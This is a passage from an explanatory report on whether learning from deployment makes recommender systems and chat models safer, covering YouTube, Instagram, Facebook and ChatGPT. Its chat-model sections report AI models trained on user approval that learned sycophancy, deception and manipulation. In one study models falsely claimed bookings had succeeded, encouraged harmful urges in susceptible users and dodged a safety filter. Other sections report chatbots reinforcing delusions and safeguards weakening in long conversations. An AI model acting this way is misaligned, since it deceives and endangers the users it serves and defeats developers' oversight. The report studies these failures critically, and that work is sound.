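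Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and 3% at their lowest in June 2019. That is broadly consistent with YouTube's claims, although the company was measuring watch time. But recommendations from popular videos should count for more, because more people see them. When they do, the rate began to climb again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

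Changes in individual channels' shares help explain the rebound. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards, while five others rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, and YouTube seems to have treated them as trustworthy sources. As with Waymo's freeway repairs, the fix worked on cases the company already knew about but not on similar ones.

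Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned to get around the system, YouTube may have struggled to automate work that people had been doing by hand, or it may have relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or watched less. They favour no single explanation, but conclude that deciding what to demote is "a question of policy more than technology". As evidence, they note that YouTube recommended almost no videos on the topics it had singled out, and none promoting coronavirus conspiracy theories, but kept recommending videos about QAnon, a political conspiracy theory that the FBI considered likely to motivate violence.

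The study could have overstated the improvement for two reasons. The classifier relied most heavily on comments, but the data left out videos with comments disabled, and conspiracy videos are more likely to have them disabled. The study also used no viewing history, so it could not show whether YouTube improved its recommendations for people who already watched conspiracy videos.

In a 2023 study, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues analyzed the 2020 browsing of 1,181 Americans. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who tended to have high levels of racial or gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else. In an audit published the same year, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 simulated users with different viewing histories. At most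 2.5% of recommendations were for extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, but about 36% of the simulated users received at least one. Neither study has comparable data from before YouTube's 2019 change, so they can't show whether it reduced these recommendations.

### What teenagers told Instagram

The most detailed evidence of concentrated harm comes from Instagram's own research. In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from sexual advances to too many adverts. Instagram (2024), an internal report that became a court exhibit, explains that an existing survey focused on experiences that broke Instagram's rules, while this one also covered other causes of distress.

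Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports that the survey collected 270,000 responses and that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. In the same age group, 19% said they had seen unwanted nudity and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). This age group had the highest rates for eight of the 22 problems, more than any other age group.

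These results are compatible with Meta's low prevalence figures, because a teenager sees many posts in a week and a tiny rate per view can add up to a substantial weekly risk. The survey also covered private messages and measured what bothered people rather than what broke the rules. About 69% of those who had received unwanted sexual advances said it happened in messages, so Instagram could not have prevented most of this harm by ranking posts differently. But 94% of the advances came from strangers, and a recommender can connect strangers.

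Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. Some caution is warranted, since only 67.5% of respondents reached the question about age. But even if the true figure for unwanted advances were half as high, about one in 15 young teenagers would still receive them each week. Repeated surveys can also show a trend if people misreport to the same extent each time, and Instagram designed this one to track its progress every half-year. Mosseri said the company does not generally share survey results.

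The survey also included an experiment that bears directly on deploy-to-learn. Instagram had kept one group of users, a holdout, from receiving the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Comparing that group with everyone else separates the effect of six months of safety work from changes in the world or in who uses the app. Users who got the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images and had less trouble posting, but they were more likely to worry about their data. The report mentions no other statistically significant improvement among the problems Instagram compared.

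That is a modest result, but six months is a short time and the test could have missed small gains. Instagram chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point, so the test could miss a reduction of less than about 8% in a problem that 13% of users report, or a reduction of nearly a third in one that 3% report.

### From finding a harm to acting on it

Instagram's data revealed several harms to teenagers years before the company took some of its strongest measures against them.

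| Finding from Instagram's data | A later measure |
|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual advances, 2021 | Teen Accounts, with tighter limits on messages, from September 2024 |
| Unwanted nudity, 2021 | A promise in late 2025 to remove nudity for teenagers |
| At one point, 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break, a reminder introduced in 2021 | Reminders on by default in late 2024 |

Meta introduced other protections during these gaps, but Take a Break is a clear example of a company finding that a fix had failed and leaving it in place. The feature suggested that young users pause after a set time on the app. When it launched, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of those who turned it on kept it on, but did not mention how few had done so. If the adoption and retention figures held at the same time, about 1.6% of teenagers had the reminder. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*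 (2026) reports his testimony that the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner. He said the low uptake was "entirely moot" once the reminders were on by default. The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta turned them on by default only after the states had sued.

Internal messages revealed at the same trial showed that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to limit the data on teenagers' exposure to harmful content in a presentation for Mosseri, because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known of the exchange, and that it made sense to check the document was accurate. The lawyers' advice contrasts with Meta's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), which presented internal research as a way to "minimize the bad" on its platforms. Companies that fear their findings will be used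 against them in court have a reason to look less hard for failures, which undermines deploy-to-learn at the detection step.

Two court cases in 2026 provided evidence about what Meta knew and disclosed, but not about whether harm per user rose or fell. In March, a New Mexico jury found that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. The jury ordered $375 million in penalties, and in August the judge added $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). The other trial, in Oakland, California, ended in August without a verdict when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states.

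Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, attributed the delays to commercial motives. He testified that Meta put profit before safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. Experiments on ranking by engagement can test this accusation more directly. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that child-safety experts and some former employees think the company's protections are for show.

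An outside audit of Teen Accounts supports some of that criticism. The campaign group Fairplay reports that teenagers using these accounts could easily end up seeing posts that promoted suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Instagram blocked searches such as "I want to starve myself", but suggested wordings that got around the block. It also recommended adult strangers to teenagers. Meta told TIME that the report was "deeply subjective" and misunderstood the tools, and that teenagers with these accounts were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact. The audit shows that these failures happen but not how often, and Meta's reply gave no figures for the reductions it claimed.

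Under the settlement, Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and tighter controls on content about self-harm and eating disorders. Meta said it was "building on our longstanding efforts" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The hard cap should at least avoid the main fault of Take a Break, because it does not depend on teenagers turning it on. To find out whether the measures reduce harm, Meta could repeat its 2021 survey, keep a control group for as long as the rollout allows, and publish the results by age.

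## What happens when users' reactions become the training signal?

Training a system on users' reactions makes it better at earning those reactions, but it can become more harmful while its approval ratings rise. Social media feeds ranked by clicks, comments, shares and other engagement have promoted angry political posts that users say they don't want. Training chat models on thumbs-up ratings can teach the models to flatter users and, in simulations, to manipulate them. These cases matter for deploy-to-learn because the deployment data help cause the failure.

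### How approval and harm can rise together

A developer rarely knows whether a reply helped the user, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a thumbs-up. Suppose people ask a chat model whether they can stop taking a medicine, and it can reply in two ways. An encouraging reply pleases 95% of users, leaves 4% indifferent and harms 1%. A careful reply pleases 85%, leaves 15% indifferent and harms nobody. The developer counts a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no reaction as 0. Even if every harmed user gives a thumbs-down, the encouraging reply averages 0.94 and the careful one only 0.85.

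Developers usually train a model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of the encouraging reply over the careful one by e^(0.09/β), where 0.09 is the gap between their scores and β is the penalty's strength. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose the model gave the encouraging reply 10% of the time before training.

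| | Share of encouraging replies | Average score | People harmed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| β = 0.1 | 21% | 0.87 | 2,100 |
| β = 0.03 | 69% | 0.91 | 6,900 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.94 | 10,000 |

The strongest training raises the score by 9% and the number of people harmed tenfold. Training would favor the careful reply only if the developer counted each harmed user as more than ten thumbs-downs. That is a low weight for a serious injury, but a rating button can't give a harmed user's response that extra weight. Harmed users may not even press thumbs-down, because someone who stops taking a medicine may feel fine until long after the conversation.

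A user's rating reflects how much a reply helped, plus some error. A search for the highest-rated replies therefore also favors replies whose ratings overstate their benefit. A model can produce countless replies, and the more of them the developer searches, the larger this error tends to be.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when training on users' reactions leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sycophancy grows if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring replies. By the same reasoning, training would reduce sycophancy if people consistently preferred replies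 that weren't sycophantic.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal point system, based on company documents. A like was worth one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five. A significant comment or reshare was worth 30, so one furious comment could count as much as 30 likes. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017.

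Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve well-being, because research suggested that talking to friends was better for people than passively watching videos. According to internal documents, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had been falling. By the company's measures, the change worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

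Facebook's data scientists then found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts spread while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Both had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but the company's own researchers also reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the new formula rewarded reshares.

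Facebook's experiments on users suggested milder effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from leaked documents and a workshop with staff of several platforms. In one 2018 test, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that Facebook had kept on the old one for six months. But this kind of test can't measure the harm that the Polish party described, because if a party writes angrier posts to suit the new formula, people in the comparison group see them too.

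Outside evidence is limited. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, sampled posts published from 2012 to 2023 on the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They report that the 2018 change sharply raised the political share of these posts, because the number of non-political posts fell. However, they counted what the pages published rather than what Facebook displayed, so they could not observe the ranking directly. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) also concludes that more detailed data is needed to establish the precise role of the weights.

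Facebook's staff found the fault and developed fixes. One was to stop favouring posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares far down a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning if it significantly reduced the interactions that the 2018 formula rewarded.

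Another repair involved no such tradeoff. When Facebook finally reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team tracks down the problems. That is a fair description of deploy-to-learn, but in this case Facebook already had the data it needed and was slow to act on it.

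### Experiments on engagement ranking

It is hard to tell from popularity alone whether an algorithm favours anger or users chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated the two on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings were spread in the chronological feed.

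| Users' ratings | Algorithm's choices compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row matters most. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet users said they valued the political tweets it chose less than those in a plain list of recent tweets. For tweets in general, the algorithm did slightly better than the list, so engagement has some use as a proxy for what users value and fails mainly on political tweets.

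Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers switched some users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Those users lost the measures of quality that the platforms' usual ranking included alongside engagement. These results suggest that the harm comes from relying too much on engagement, rather than from ranking posts at all.

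In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such a feed over weeks rather than minutes. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. It did not measurably change their well-being or their hostility to the other party.

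Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A shift in political opinion is not in itself a safety failure, and X's owners may have shaped the algorithm in ways unrelated to engagement. Still, the result suggests that fixing a system may not reverse the changes it has already caused in its users.

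Two experiments altered the ranking with browser extensions, without the platforms' help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues showed X users fewer or more posts expressing hostility to political opponents. Seeing fewer made people less angry and sad while they used the feed, and seeing more did the opposite. Neither change significantly affected how often people reshared or favourited posts.

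In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, including some that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The effect on polarization was small and only just statistically significant, and the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

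These experiments found little sign of serious average harm. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But as with the prevalence of harmful content, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. For example, diet videos may not affect most viewers but may hurt those with an eating disorder.

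### Asking users what they value

Platforms can also ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-sorted roughly 20 tweets for each person by whether that person said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But the hostility fell mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely value posts that make them more hostile to their opponents. The researchers largely avoided this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets.

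Facebook tried something similar on a live feed in 2020, using a model that predicted whether people would call a political post "worth your time". Cunningham and colleagues report that this cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. A later test made more use of the button for dismissing a post and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Dismissing a post is also a user reaction, so some reactions are better proxies than others.

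The length of a test also matters. Platforms typically try out a change for a week or two. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some measures of quality, such as its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, a company that relied on the short test would have chosen the version that people used less in the long run.

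Surveys still measure only what users notice and care about. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced polarization, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). A company optimizing for those reports might have rejected the rankings.

### Training a chat model on simulated users

Chat models pose a danger that feeds mostly don't, because a model writes its own content and can adapt it to one person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users because exposing real ones would have been unethical. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It held short conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. The researchers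 trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, let the new version talk to the simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings in which approval and benefit could plausibly diverge.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
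| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Answers on disputed topics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well. No one had told it to lie or manipulate. Its replies varied slightly at random, and training reinforced the ones that earned approval.

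In that first test, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore ran it again with only 2% of users susceptible. These users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the susceptible users and to give everyone else sensible advice. The exact wording of the cues didn't matter, and the effect persisted when no background described a user as gullible.

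This is worse than the example of the two replies about medicine, where the model has to give everyone the same reply. A model that can recognise susceptible users gets their approval without losing anyone else's. In a service with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people, but a tester posing as an ordinary customer would see nothing wrong.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The other used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then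 learned a subtler behaviour that the filter missed and training still rewarded: it steered users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the model's harmful behavior. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

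The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, not how many there are. They call their advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful step usually had a good experience and rewarded the model for it. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. However, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

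A language model judge could recognise the harmful therapy and political replies when it was shown the conversations that had produced them, which favours learning from use. Only the developer has those conversations, so deployment data could expose a failure that public tests miss, if someone examines the conversations for harm instead of counting thumbs-ups.

### What happened with real users

Meta tried similar training on its public chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later.

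Researchers trained three versions of a chat model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on users' heart reactions, and gave each at least a million real prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the one with a small weight received 9.7% more of them and the one with a larger weight received 28% more. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The larger weight reduced helpfulness more, while the drop in safety was similar in both. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

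That failure is silly but not dangerous, and Han and colleagues think careful balancing can control it. More seriously, the reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty.

Meta's later work on chatbots that play characters used users' reactions more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took their main reward from trained annotators because signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Of those signals, they ended up using only predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat, and only to select training examples. The goal was still engagement, which seven of the eight released versions increased in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure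 of depth. Those tests can't show whether people were better off for chatting more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

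The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations), and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report testing the same update without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

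OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

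The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and so favored much the same behavior that training had rewarded.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics looked good, and to give more weight to expert testers.

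Supporters of deploy-to-learn can fairly cite this case. Within three days, public use exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company withdrew the update quickly and changed its procedures. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been much less common a year earlier and that laboratory testing could not easily have revealed.

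But the case also counts against the broader claim that learning from use makes systems safer. User data had probably helped to cause the fault, and a trial with real users had encouraged OpenAI to release the update. Expert testers had noticed something before the public did, and Williams and colleagues had described the mechanism the year before. The rollback only returned ChatGPT to its earlier behaviour, just as a perfect repair of Waymo's school-bus fault would have returned its cars to their state before the faulty update. OpenAI did not publish how often the model was sycophantic before, during or after the update, so the episode doesn't show a falling failure rate. It is also weak evidence of how later versions treat people in crisis.

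Using deployment data as a reward, in the form of users' thumbs-ups, probably pushed the model towards flattery. But OpenAI also monitored the model's behaviour in early use, partly through users' feedback, and this led it to withdraw the update.

### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

User ratings may not correct flattery, because experiments suggest that many users don't dislike it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chat models that either validated them or did not. Those who received validation became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on trust and intention to return held across scenarios and kinds of participant, so they don't seem to come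 only from an unusually vulnerable minority.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who recognised flattery in ChatGPT and stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." People who discuss sycophancy online are probably more alert to it than most, so these accounts don't show how common such resistance is. Resistance could even make ratings less reliable, because if people who dislike flattery stop chatting, they also stop rating conversations, and a larger share of the ratings then comes from people who enjoy it.

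More capable models may also be better at flattering users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training rewards, argues that larger models are more sycophantic because they infer more accurately what a user already believes. These models may agree with a user's mistaken belief even when they could answer correctly.

These findings cast doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where people come to regret what they first enjoyed, as YouTube's viewers apparently did with tabloid-style videos. But if flattery makes people trust a model more and return to it, they could remain satisfied for years, and the remedy may not help. To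 detect that harm, a developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the model, such as whether its medical advice was correct or whether two people who quarreled made up.

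## Have chat models improved where the harm is gravest?

Chat models now respond much better to people who are openly in crisis than they did in early 2025. They are less reliable when the danger emerges slowly over a long conversation, or when a distressed person asks for help with a task such as writing a story. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to bypass the best safeguards against misuse, though they usually succeed. None of this evidence shows whether fewer users are seriously harmed.

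### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

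By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was still 0.15%, that was about 1.35 million people a week. Many would have been in distress whether or not they used ChatGPT, so the figure measures how many people need a good reply, without showing how many get a bad one.

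The estimates are rough because the conversations are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches all of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift the numbers a lot, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

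### How much did ChatGPT's replies improve?

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to handle these conversations better. More than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the model's. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and counted any reply that did not fully comply with them as poor. It measured the improvement in three ways.

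| | Fall in poor replies in real use (estimate) | Fall in poor replies, judged by clinicians | Good replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians should have found the larger improvement, because GPT-5 had already improved on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Combined with the 65% reduction in the automated tests, that would be a reduction of about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%.

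Part of the gap is probably due to the clinicians judging difficult conversations, where improvement is harder. But the automated graders also apply the kind of guidance that OpenAI used to train the model, so they may miss faults in that guidance. The clinicians' judgments are better evidence on hard cases, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Another weakness of the automated tests is that they exaggerate how much almost any new model has improved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety documentation, explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each fail in ten situations out of 100, but in different ones, then on a test made up of the first model's ten failures, the first scores zero and the second scores 100%.

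The addendum also includes older tests, which are less closely tied to the weaknesses of the August version. This table converts its scores into failure rates.

| Test | August version | October version | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
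| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

OpenAI focused on mental health and emotional reliance, so some of the larger gains there are surely real. But on the older self-harm tests, where a failure could most directly lead to a death, failures fell by a little under half. OpenAI chose all these tests to be difficult, so their failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

This is one of the better cases for deploy-to-learn. OpenAI could see from real conversations where the model was failing, and clinicians supplied a standard that did not depend on whether users liked the replies. But the company could have acted sooner. The MIT Media Lab had studied heavy users of ChatGPT with OpenAI, and an article on the lab's website describes how safety researchers proposed reminding users to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and the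 idea lapsed until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

A shortage of staff also limited detection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. OpenAI has since used AI judges to search millions of conversations for failures, including some that users seem not to have noticed. This could fix a serious weakness in using deployment data to repair models, since a person losing touch with reality is unlikely to report that the chatbot is encouraging them.

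### What did independent tests find?

In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 versions of chat models released between May 2024 and July 2026. In the test, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania held more than 50,000 conversations with the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations, which Transluce used to make these users more realistic. Deployment data can therefore help outsiders test models as well as help developers fix them.

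The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped people reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test those three older models only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

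*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead, taken from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In their 391,562 messages, the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of replies. Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people, gave newer models each stretch up to a certain message, and had another model judge their next reply.

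| Model | Replies with delusional content | Replies that discouraged harm when they should have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

OpenAI's models appear to get worse and then better in these figures, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because it had written most of the original replies and Moore and colleagues had picked conversations that went wrong. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-5.4 largely avoids this problem. Delusional replies halved between the two, and replies that discouraged harm became almost five times as common, a substantial gain in the behaviour that matters most. Even so, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage harm in more than a third of the replies where it should have.

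Other companies' models did not improve so consistently. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged an emotional or romantic bond in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One version of Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's AI company, did so in 53.4%. Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's release date and how well it behaved. Their results come from only 18 people, and the judge agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

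### Why did safeguards weaken in long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might point someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer its training should have prevented. This is dangerous because people in a prolonged crisis may have the longest conversations. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* describes a lawsuit over the death of a teenager named Adam. According to the suit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did.

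OpenAI said only that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This is probably because a chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages, the conversation may be unlike anything in the model's safety training. If the model has been agreeing with a delusion, those earlier replies may also make it more likely to keep agreeing.

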